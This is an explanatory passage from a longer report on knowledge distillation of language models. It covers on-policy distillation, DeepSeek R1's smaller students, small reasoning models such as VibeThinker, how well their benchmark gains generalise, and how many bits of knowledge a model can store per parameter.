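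Distillation beats ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the teacher must already exist or have other uses that justify training it. If a developer trains a teacher for just one student, using the same total compute for ordinary training gives a lower loss. Second, the student's compute, or its number of training tokens, must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough text, ordinary training always catches up and usually does better, because an ordinarily trained model learns from the text itself, while a distilled student depends on a teacher whose loss may not suit it.

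The threshold may help explain why developers disagree about distillation in pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues list several families of models that improved with it, including Google's Gemma, and one report of the opposite. Today's small models often train on thousands of tokens per parameter, where a teacher should help least.

But this law only describes loss on ordinary web text. A student can get much better at mathematics by training on a teacher's worked solutions while barely improving at predicting web pages.

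### Training on text the teacher wrote

Training on a teacher's text requires only the teacher's answers. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict the answers token by token, as if people had written them. The two models can have different vocabularies, and the teacher can be a closed commercial system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities for this reason.

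Each token carries less information when the student sees only a sampled word instead of the teacher's full probabilities. In the cat example, the student would see one word per sample, and about seven times in ten it would be "mat". According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, such samples are an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so the student has the same target as with full probabilities but needs more text to learn it.

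The developer can also improve the teacher's answers before training the student on them. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, used the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to teach the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They gave the teacher long, carefully written prompts, many of which asked it to reason step by step, and trained the students to give the resulting answers to a short prompt. On some datasets the students matched or beat the teacher. But the teacher had only a plain prompt in that comparison, so the students' results were partly due to the better prompts used to produce their training answers.

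Much of the text in a fixed set of teacher answers is wasted on things the student can already do. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) instead chose data based on the student's current state. In each round, the student answered a pool of questions, and the researchers picked the thousand on which its own answers had the highest loss, meaning the lowest confidence. A teacher, usually GPT-4o, then wrote a new question modelled on each of these and a reasoned answer to it. The researchers retrained the student from its starting point on all the data collected so far.

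Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data than the best selection methods to reach the same score, across four sets of math and logic problems and students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Selecting questions by the student's loss on its own answer worked better than using its loss on the correct answer. It also worked better than having the teacher judge which questions were hard, which took far more of the teacher's compute. The method works because hard questions led the teacher to write hard questions on average, though the difficulty of any one question was only weakly related to that of the questions written from it.

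Training a student on text written by its teacher has two well-known weaknesses. First, the student may pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy, a problem Thinking Machines cites from earlier research. Second, errors can compound. The student trains only on situations the teacher gets into, so after a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. This problem is much worse in long answers. If a student had a one-in-a-thousand chance of straying at each token and never recovered, it would stay on track through a 100-token answer about 90% of the time, but through a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

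### Why reasoning traces carry more than answers

A teacher's text can be a bare answer or a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the answer. For the problem 17 × 24, a student trained on bare answers has to produce 408 immediately after the question. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so the whole multiplication has to fit into very few passes. A trace might read 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Each step is easy given the text before it. The steps also act as a memory because they go back into the network as input. A longer problem gets more calculation because it takes more tokens.

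A trace also shows which procedure leads to the answer. Many procedures give 408 for this one question, including memorising it, and a student trained on answers has to find one that works in general by comparing a great many problems. With a trace, the probability that training tries to raise is a product of small predictions:

P(trace and answer | question) = Π P(next token | question and all earlier tokens)

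A student model trained on a full solution gets a correction at every token. If it trains on only the answer, it has just a few tokens to correct, and an error in one of them does not show which hidden step went wrong. Abdin and colleagues saw the same advantage in solutions written in the order in which a model must produce them.

Reasoning traces also take more compute to train on, because they are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). A comparison on the same number of problems therefore gives the traces much more training compute. In its experiments, one teacher answered identical questions with its reasoning mode on and off. The study found that training a larger student on ordinary answers was a compute-efficient default. Where reasoning helped, using traces for 25% to 50% of the data gave most of the benefit.

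### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with compounding error by training the student on its own text. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing its next action.) The student first writes an attempt at a problem. The teacher then processes the attempt once, without writing anything, and returns the probability it would have given to each token. Each token receives a reward:

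reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), a token's reward is positive when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and negative when the teacher assigns it a lower one. A training step then makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

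Thinking Machines compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, with only the game's result as feedback. Training on teacher text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade every move the learner makes. In one example, a student with 4 billion parameters treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began each mistaken step. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

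Averaged over the student's choices, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is now weighted by the student's probabilities q. Student B from the earlier example writes "equation" 29% of the time and gets a reward of −3.4 for it. It would get +3.4 for "sofa", but it writes "sofa" only 1% of the time. If it never wrote "sofa", it could not learn to do so from the reward. On-policy distillation therefore improves what a student can already do but is weak at adding anything new, so developers usually train the student on teacher text first.

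The method needs more access to the large model than its text alone, but less than full probability matching requires. A service that returns only its own answers can't be used to score another model's answers. One probability per token is enough in principle, but many researchers compare probabilities for the 16 tokens that the student rates highest, as in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026). This avoids handling the whole vocabulary.

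Alibaba's Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation improved a student model more than reinforcement learning did, in about a tenth of the processor time. The student had 8 billion parameters, was already trained on teacher text, and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800.

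Thinking Machines reproduced the effect with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% after training on 400,000 teacher answers. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than further training on teacher text, depending on whether one counts the compute used to generate that text. The estimate relies on extrapolation, because nobody ran the longer training. It also leaves out the compute for the first 400,000 answers, which both methods need, and including it reduces the saving to roughly 4 times. The teacher in this experiment was a fully trained model of the same size as the student, so the student learned nothing that required a larger network. This teacher worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model used for the compute figures.

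Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar ran a more controlled test in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026). They trained students of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters with each direction of the KL divergence, changing only whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. The best accuracy across three reasoning tasks was 72% with the student's own text and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the divergence mattered more. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% under every setting when the divergence was weighted by the teacher's probabilities, but ranged from 35% to 72% when it was weighted by the student's.

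The student's own text did give 10% to 15% higher accuracy on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but that lead did not reliably last after later reinforcement learning. Answer length probably explains much of the contrast with the AIME results. Answers in the three tasks averaged only about 100 tokens, so errors had little room to compound. When Piskorz and colleagues used mathematical solutions averaging 622 tokens, on-policy distillation performed better, though they ran each condition only once.

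### When a stronger teacher does not help

A higher-scoring teacher can be useless in on-policy distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested two teachers on a 1.5-billion-parameter student that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on traces from its R1 reasoning model. One teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series, and the other was the student itself after another group had trained it further with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher, but the student gained nothing from it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

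Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and used the reinforcement-trained model as the student. Distilling from either of DeepSeek's original models, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, lowered the student's performance to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the student. The two teachers' predictions on the student's own text were practically the same. Both teachers had been trained on the same data with the same recipe, and this method transferred nothing new from the larger one.

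The student copies a pattern of choices, which need not lead to correct answers. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared training on problems the teachers could solve with training on those they could not. A teacher that shared the student's training recipe but then received additional training improved the student even when the teacher failed every problem in the set, and the gains were slightly larger than on problems it solved. A teacher trained only with the shared recipe did not help, even when it solved every problem.

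Researchers do not yet agree on how to predict which teacher will work. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the most capable teacher in its set was the least effective, and concluded that a good teacher gives higher probability to the student's correct attempts than to its wrong ones. But Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter teacher, which did not help its student, passed a similar test. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, it rated the correct one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher that worked. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that its corrections at different tokens partly cancelled out.

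Some mismatches between teacher and student can be repaired. When a 4-billion-parameter teacher reasoned in a different style from its student, Li and colleagues first trained the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers. After on-policy distillation, the student reached a higher final score than it did without this preparation.

The longer a student's reasoning runs, the less it resembles what the teacher would have written, and the less reliable the teacher's grading becomes. Li and colleagues measured this by letting the teacher take over partway through. The teacher's continuation raised accuracy by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of the student's work, but by only 2 points after 16,000. In training, attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 or more, the student's progress eventually collapsed, starting from the last tokens and spreading backwards.

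## How close do small reasoning models come to their teachers?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models that it had trained on text generated by R1. The smaller models range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and all learned from the same data, so their scores show how much of R1's skill was transferred at each size.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained both R1 and its smaller students. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition from 15.6% to 77.9% in R1-Zero, a version with no other training after pretraining. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It gave these students no reinforcement learning because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone.

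### The R1 students

The table shows R1 and the four students built on Qwen models (B stands for billion parameters). AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students. MATH-500 has 500 mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
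|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student scores less than 5 points below R1 on MATH-500, but 24 points below it on AIME and 22 below it on GPQA. The 1.5B student still solves most of MATH-500, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

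The models' scores on MATH-500 look similar partly because the problems are too easy to show the differences between good models. R1 gets 2.7% of them wrong, the 7B student 7.2% and the 1.5B student 16.1%, so the smallest student makes about six times as many mistakes as its teacher.

The compute saving depends just as much on the test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation from R1 cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and the compute needed for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds so large a difference suspicious and warns against reading a general saving from either test. A likely reason for it is that worked solutions teach the steps that MATH requires, whereas many GPQA questions also require facts that the student must already have. (Epoch AI says the students learned from R1's full probabilities,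 but DeepSeek reports only fine-tuning on written examples.)

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 32B student uses all of its parameters, so it needs about 86% as much compute per token as R1. It saves a lot of memory but little compute. Only the smaller students save a lot of compute, and they also lose the most performance.

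The students score lower than R1 on AIME partly because they don't reliably reach answers they are capable of finding. DeepSeek also had the models answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the 7B student from 55.5% to 83.3% and R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%, leaving them one problem apart on a 30-problem test. If the 7B student's solutions are as long as R1's, its 64 attempts take about 12 times the compute of a single attempt by R1. The 1.5B student reached only 52.7% with 64 attempts, so repeated attempts do not bring every student close to R1.

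The starting model matters as well as its size. A 70B student built on Llama scored 70.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition, slightly below the 32B student built on Qwen. It did slightly better than the Qwen student on GPQA, a set of science questions, scoring 65.2%.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason by trial and error, as R1 did, without a teacher. It gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. The gap was smaller on GPQA (55.0% to 62.1%) and under 3 points on MATH-500.

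R1-Zero had trained for a similar number of steps, 10,400, and reached 77.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore led the 32B model to discover much less than the 671B one, yet a 32B model could learn most of what the larger one had discovered, as the discovery claim predicts. DeepSeek's early attempts are also consistent with this claim. Reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

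Models of that size can do better than this, though. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek applied about 10,000 training updates to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before there were any reasoning models whose traces could have been in its training data. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction training.

The Qwen team at Alibaba got much further with 32 billion parameters. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen3-32B on a small set of reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, an earlier model of the same size, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems. After two more stages of general training, Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% on AIME 2024, above both R1 and R1's 32B student. This is not a clean comparison of training methods, because Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens and its base model was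 probably stronger than the one DeepSeek used. But it shows that the 47.0% score reflected one base model and one recipe, and that a 32B model can match R1 at competition mathematics without training on R1's outputs.

When a good teacher already exists, distillation still takes less compute than reinforcement learning. For Qwen's 8B model, on-policy distillation took a tenth of the processor time and raised the AIME 2025 score from 42.8% to 65.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 55.5%. That 10-point advantage was even larger than the one on AIME 2024. On GPQA, the two methods ended only 2 points apart.

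Yang and colleagues also measured the share of AIME problems the 8B model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on one exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. They conclude that a teacher expands what the student can explore, which reinforcement learning did not do. The evidence is thin, because each increase amounts to one extra problem.

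*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) paired a 1.7B Qwen model that scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 with an 8B teacher improved by reinforcement learning. Its distillation method raised the student's score above 41% within 150 updates. Reinforcement learning alone reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. The score was still rising under reinforcement learning, so some of the gap may reflect slower learning rather than a lower ceiling.

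### How many examples does a student need?

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to around 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate. Other researchers have had surprisingly good results with far fewer.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini reasoning model write a reasoning trace for each. They dropped questions that a 7B or 32B Qwen model could solve. They then drew problems from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 in total. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about 7 processor-hours.

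The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers kept it from stopping too early by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its reasoning. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000, but training on 1,000 randomly picked examples gave much worse results.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, yet the student gained 23 points from training on them, so it can't have learned mainly from their answers. It seems to have learned to work at length, check its work and change its approach, using mathematics it already had from pretraining.

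*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that if a base model already holds the knowledge a subject needs, a few well-made examples are enough to show it how to apply that knowledge. The paper's model, trained on 817 examples, scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier fine-tuned models had reached 6.5% and 59.2% with about a hundred times as much data.

Ye and colleagues chose their 817 examples from tens of millions of problems, using strong models, including R1 and its 32B student, to discard the ones that were too easy. This search probably took much more compute than the training. More examples from a strong teacher still help. Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 63.3% on AIME 2024 for Bespoke-32B, which was trained on 17,000 examples from R1. R1's own 32B student, trained on 800,000, scored 72.6%. A thousand examples seem to be enough to get a capable model to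 reason, but not to make it match R1.

### Very small students and long traces

The base model has to be capable enough before distillation. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. One set had long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and the other had short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the six Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

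| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

All five students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. The four Llama students switched in the same size range. Some differences are small enough to be chance, especially since AIME and one other test have so few problems, but the pattern held for all ten students. Replacing a 3B teacher with a 72B one produced a weaker version of the same pattern, which is an example of the capacity gap. The 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one long trace to four short solutions, better than with either kind alone.

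Very small models can learn long reasoning, but they apparently need either much more training on long traces or a better grounding in the subject before the traces help. The 3B student trained only on long traces solved one AIME problem out of 30. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, half its size, solved 28.9% after training on a hundred times as many examples. Li and colleagues also found a smaller disadvantage in a 1.5B model that had already specialised in mathematics.

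### Small models with reinforcement learning of their own

DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its students' training and expected that adding it would help substantially. The Chinese company Sina Weibo has since shown how large the gain could be. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 6.7% on AIME 2024. Their model, VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 80.3%, just above R1 and more than 50 points above R1's student of the same size. It also beat R1 on AIME 2025 (74.4% to 70.0%) and on HMMT 2025, a harder competition (50.4% to 41.7%). All the training after pretraining took 3,900 processor-hours, worth about $7,800.

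In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on worked solutions, saving copies along the way and testing each on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each subject they kept the copy most likely to find at least one correct solution in several attempts, then averaged the parameters of the four. They wanted a model that tries many approaches, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes produces.

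In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempted each problem several times, and training gave most weight to problems it solved about half the time. If p is the fraction of correct attempts, the weight is

w = exp(−λ × [p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)])

where λ sets how sharply training concentrates on these problems. With λ = 1, a problem solved in half of the attempts has a weight of 1, and one solved in nine attempts out of ten has a weight of about 0.69. Problems at the edge of the model's ability teach it the most, since its attempts include both successes to strengthen and failures to weaken.

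The result shows that R1's 1.5B student was far from the limit of its size, and that its 28.9% reflected how DeepSeek had trained it. It does not show that a small model can do without a teacher, because Xu and colleagues call the first stage distillation. They also give no score for the model between the two stages, so how much reinforcement learning contributed is unknown.

In the follow-up, *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (June 2026) doubled the model's size and used "strong teacher models" to write several solutions to every problem. They then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, then code, then science. They next trained the model on the best solutions from each of these stages, so that it acted as its own teacher. VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, compared with 94.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

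The order was very different on GPQA, where VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, DeepSeek V3.2 82.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%. Extra attempts helped little there, since more reasoning can correct a mistake in a derivation more easily than it can supply a missing fact. When VibeThinker-3B wrote 32 solutions, checked the main claims in each and chose the best-supported answer, its score rose from 89.3% to 95.4% on HMMT 2025, but only to 72.9% on GPQA.

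### How far behind the frontier are they?

The comparison that Xu and colleagues published with VibeThinker-3B includes most of the leading small models of early 2026. The table shows the best score among that comparison's models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, next to the score of an early frontier model that did at least as well. The o1 scores come from the Qwen3 report and the others from the VibeThinker comparison.

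| Test | Best model under 10B by June 2026 | Earlier frontier model | Release of the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | VibeThinker-3B, 91.4% | Grok 4, 91.7% | July 2025 |
| HMMT 2025 | VibeThinker-3B, 89.3% | Grok 4, 90.0% | July 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | VibeThinker-3B, 80.2% | GPT-5, 84.5% | August 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3.5-4B, 76.2% | o1, 78.0% | December 2024 |

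The best small models were 10 or 11 months behind the frontier in mathematics and programming contests, and up to a year and a half behind on science questions. These estimates are rough because the scores come from different developers with different test settings, and because a frontier model outside the two comparisons may have reached the same score earlier.

The GPQA row also complicates Xu and colleagues' proposed explanation for their results, which is that reasoning compresses well into few parameters while broad knowledge takes many. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, yet it scored 6 points higher on GPQA and 10 points lower on AIME 2026. At least part of VibeThinker-3B's weakness in science therefore seems to come from its specialisation in mathematics and code, or from its older base model, rather than from its size. Qwen3.5-4B also beat R1's 71.5% on GPQA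 with less than a hundredth of R1's parameters.

### Do the matches hold on other tests?

Even before reasoning models, researchers questioned whether students that seemed to match their teachers really did. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that, on tasks the training answers did not cover well, the students had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and the researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

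The R1 students had over 25 times as much text to learn from, and they improved on problems with definite answers, where style doesn't affect the score. But the older question of how well a student does outside its training material still applies to them. The Qwen3 report includes tests of R1 and its students on a wide range of tasks. The table compares R1 with its 32B student, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, one of the Qwen team's two teacher models.

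| Test | R1 | R1's 32B student | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 72.9 | 67.3 |
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 44.6 | 75.0 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam knowledge) | 92.9 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| Multi-IF (following instructions) | 67.7 | 31.3 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| BFCL v3 (using software tools) | 56.9 | 53.5 | 70.3 | 68.1 |

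The 2025 AIME was held in February, after DeepSeek had released R1 and its students, so the problems were new to all of them. R1 scored 10 points lower than on the 2024 exam and its 32B student scored 23 lower, which widened the gap between them from 7 points to 20. The 14B student dropped 25 points, and an 8B student built on Llama dropped 23. The 2024 problems had been public for almost a year before the students were released, so leaked problems may have raised their earlier scores. The students' skill may also have been more fragile and failed sooner on unfamiliar problems. These scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 2024 figures are also identical to DeepSeek's own, so different teams may have tested the models on the two exams.

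Translation had an even stronger effect. On the 2024 problems translated into 55 languages, R1 lost 6 points and its 32B student lost 28. The 70B Llama student fell from 70.0% to 29.3%. Leaked problems don't explain such a large gap with R1 well, because translation left the mathematics unchanged. The students had learned to solve these problems in the languages of their training text, and much of that skill did not carry over to other languages.

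Losses on everyday tasks were just as uneven. The 32B student kept most of R1's exam knowledge and came close to it at calling software tools, but R1 was weak at that task. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size with ordinary instruction training, scored 62.8% on the tool test, 9 points above the student. It scored 63.2% on Multi-IF, which tests whether a model follows instructions through a conversation in several languages, about twice the student's 31.3%. *TIME* (2025), a benchmark of questions about dates and the order of events, reports a similar result at 14 billion parameters. R1's student scored 3 points lower than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at extracting times from text and 8 points lower at locating events in time. *TIME* suggests that a reasoning model can overthink in long loops after initially retrieving the wrong information.

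Qwen3-8B follows its teacher much more evenly. It is within 10 points of Qwen3-32B on every row, and within about 2 on instructions and tools. The Qwen team trained it on answers with and without reasoning, over a wide range of tasks, and then had a teacher grade the student's own attempts. DeepSeek's students had no such grading and trained on a narrower range of general tasks. Qwen3-8B also had a smaller gap to close, since Qwen3-32B has only four times as many parameters. The team's other teacher, with 235 billion parameters, beat Qwen3-8B by 14 points on AIME 2025 and by 15 on the translated problems. Both the range of the training and the size of the gap probably matter.

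The tool test gives only limited evidence of how well a model would work as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself. It checks whether the model calls the right function with the right inputs, sometimes over several turns. A model could do that well and still lose track of what it was doing in a task lasting hours.

For the newest small models, the best test on fresh problems is a set of eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. VibeThinker-3B made four attempts at each of 32 problems and passed on 123 of the 128 attempts, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Xu and colleagues published these results two weeks after the last contest, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain them. However, ten of the fourteen models compared passed at least 88% of the time, so most of the problems were too easy to separate strong models. OJBench, a harder programming test,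 does separate them. VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6% there and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 48.4%, although the two had been less than a point apart on LiveCodeBench.

The evidence for VibeThinker-1.5B is weaker. Xu and colleagues argue that AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 can't have leaked into its training, because its base model came out in September 2024. That rules out leakage during the base model's pretraining, but not during the later training, which they completed in November 2025. For that stage, they relied on removing examples that shared ten-word strings with the tests, which would miss reworded problems.

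### Mini models and their full versions

OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions of its main ones, are a useful comparison from outside open research. OpenAI does not publish their sizes, but Epoch AI infers from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters than the full models, which it takes to be their teachers.

In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Epoch AI thinks this slightly overstates how close the mini model is, because the gap is much larger on some benchmarks, especially those that require remembering many facts. Votes on single answers also misled people about models that imitated ChatGPT. Both models can handle most of the questions people ask in such comparisons.

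The gap also varies by test for GPT-5 Nano, an even smaller model. In the VibeThinker comparison, it scored 85.2% on AIME 2025, 9 points below GPT-5, and 71.2% on GPQA, 14 points below. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can preserve about 95% of a model's performance across a broad set of tests with several times less compute, but would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

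## What can a small model not hold?

VibeThinker-3B matched a model over 200 times its size at competition mathematics, but scored 12 points lower than the larger model on GPQA, where many questions also require factual knowledge. Storing facts uses some of a network's capacity, and researchers have measured how much.

### Bits per parameter

The unit of measurement is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one university from 300 equally likely ones takes about 8.2 bits (log₂ 300).

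In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated fictional people so they would know exactly how much information there was to learn. Each person had a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The details other than the name contain 47.6 bits of information per person. The researchers wrote these details into short biographies with varied sentences, then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies of up to 20 million people.

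To count what a model had learned, they looked only at the words that carry facts. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, then

bits stored = log₂(number of possible answers) − log₂(1/p)

A model that gives the right university a probability of one half has stored 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 bits, and one that is only guessing has stored none. The bits per parameter are the total bits stored over all the facts, divided by the number of parameters.

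The capacity of models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching this peak required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could answer questions about the people described in the training sentences, so they had not just memorised the sentences. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 lost almost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

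Another reason filtering helps small models is that useless text takes up capacity. When junk made up seven eighths of the training tokens, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold when the model saw each one 100 times, but only 1.3-fold when it saw each one 1,000 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold.

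Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits at 11 bits per token. Because the tokens are random, a model can only get better at predicting a string by memorising it. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger collections of strings until the total it memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

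Multiplying these figures by the number of parameters gives a model's total capacity, here in billions of bits:

| Bits per parameter | 1.3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts met 100 times) | 1.3 | 7 |
| 2 (facts met 1,000 times) | 2.6 | 14 |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 4.7 | 25.2 |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model of phi-1's size could hold 325 megabytes of facts, enough for about 55 million of the invented people if their names are left out. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold 1.75 gigabytes, or 294 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the roughly 20 billion words in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model could in principle store all of it. This is a rough guess that assumes every fact appears 1,000 times in training, which is rare for obscure facts in real text.

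The 3.6-bit figure measures raw storage, because the model only has to continue a string it has already seen. The 2-bit figure counts facts that a model learned from varied sentences and can use, and excludes whatever it stored about grammar and wording. Neither experiment required the model to do much else. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise particular passages until they reach capacity, then memorise less as they start to learn general patterns.

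The number also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, though storage again grew roughly in proportion to model size.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that proportion in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures and tuning the training settings much more carefully than earlier studies had. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of that number. But the embedding table, the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers, also grew with the facts, because every entity had its own token and its own row of parameters in the table. Once the table is counted, the result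 need not conflict with a fixed limit per parameter, and an ordinary language model can't add a row for every new person.

### Do newer models of the same size know more?

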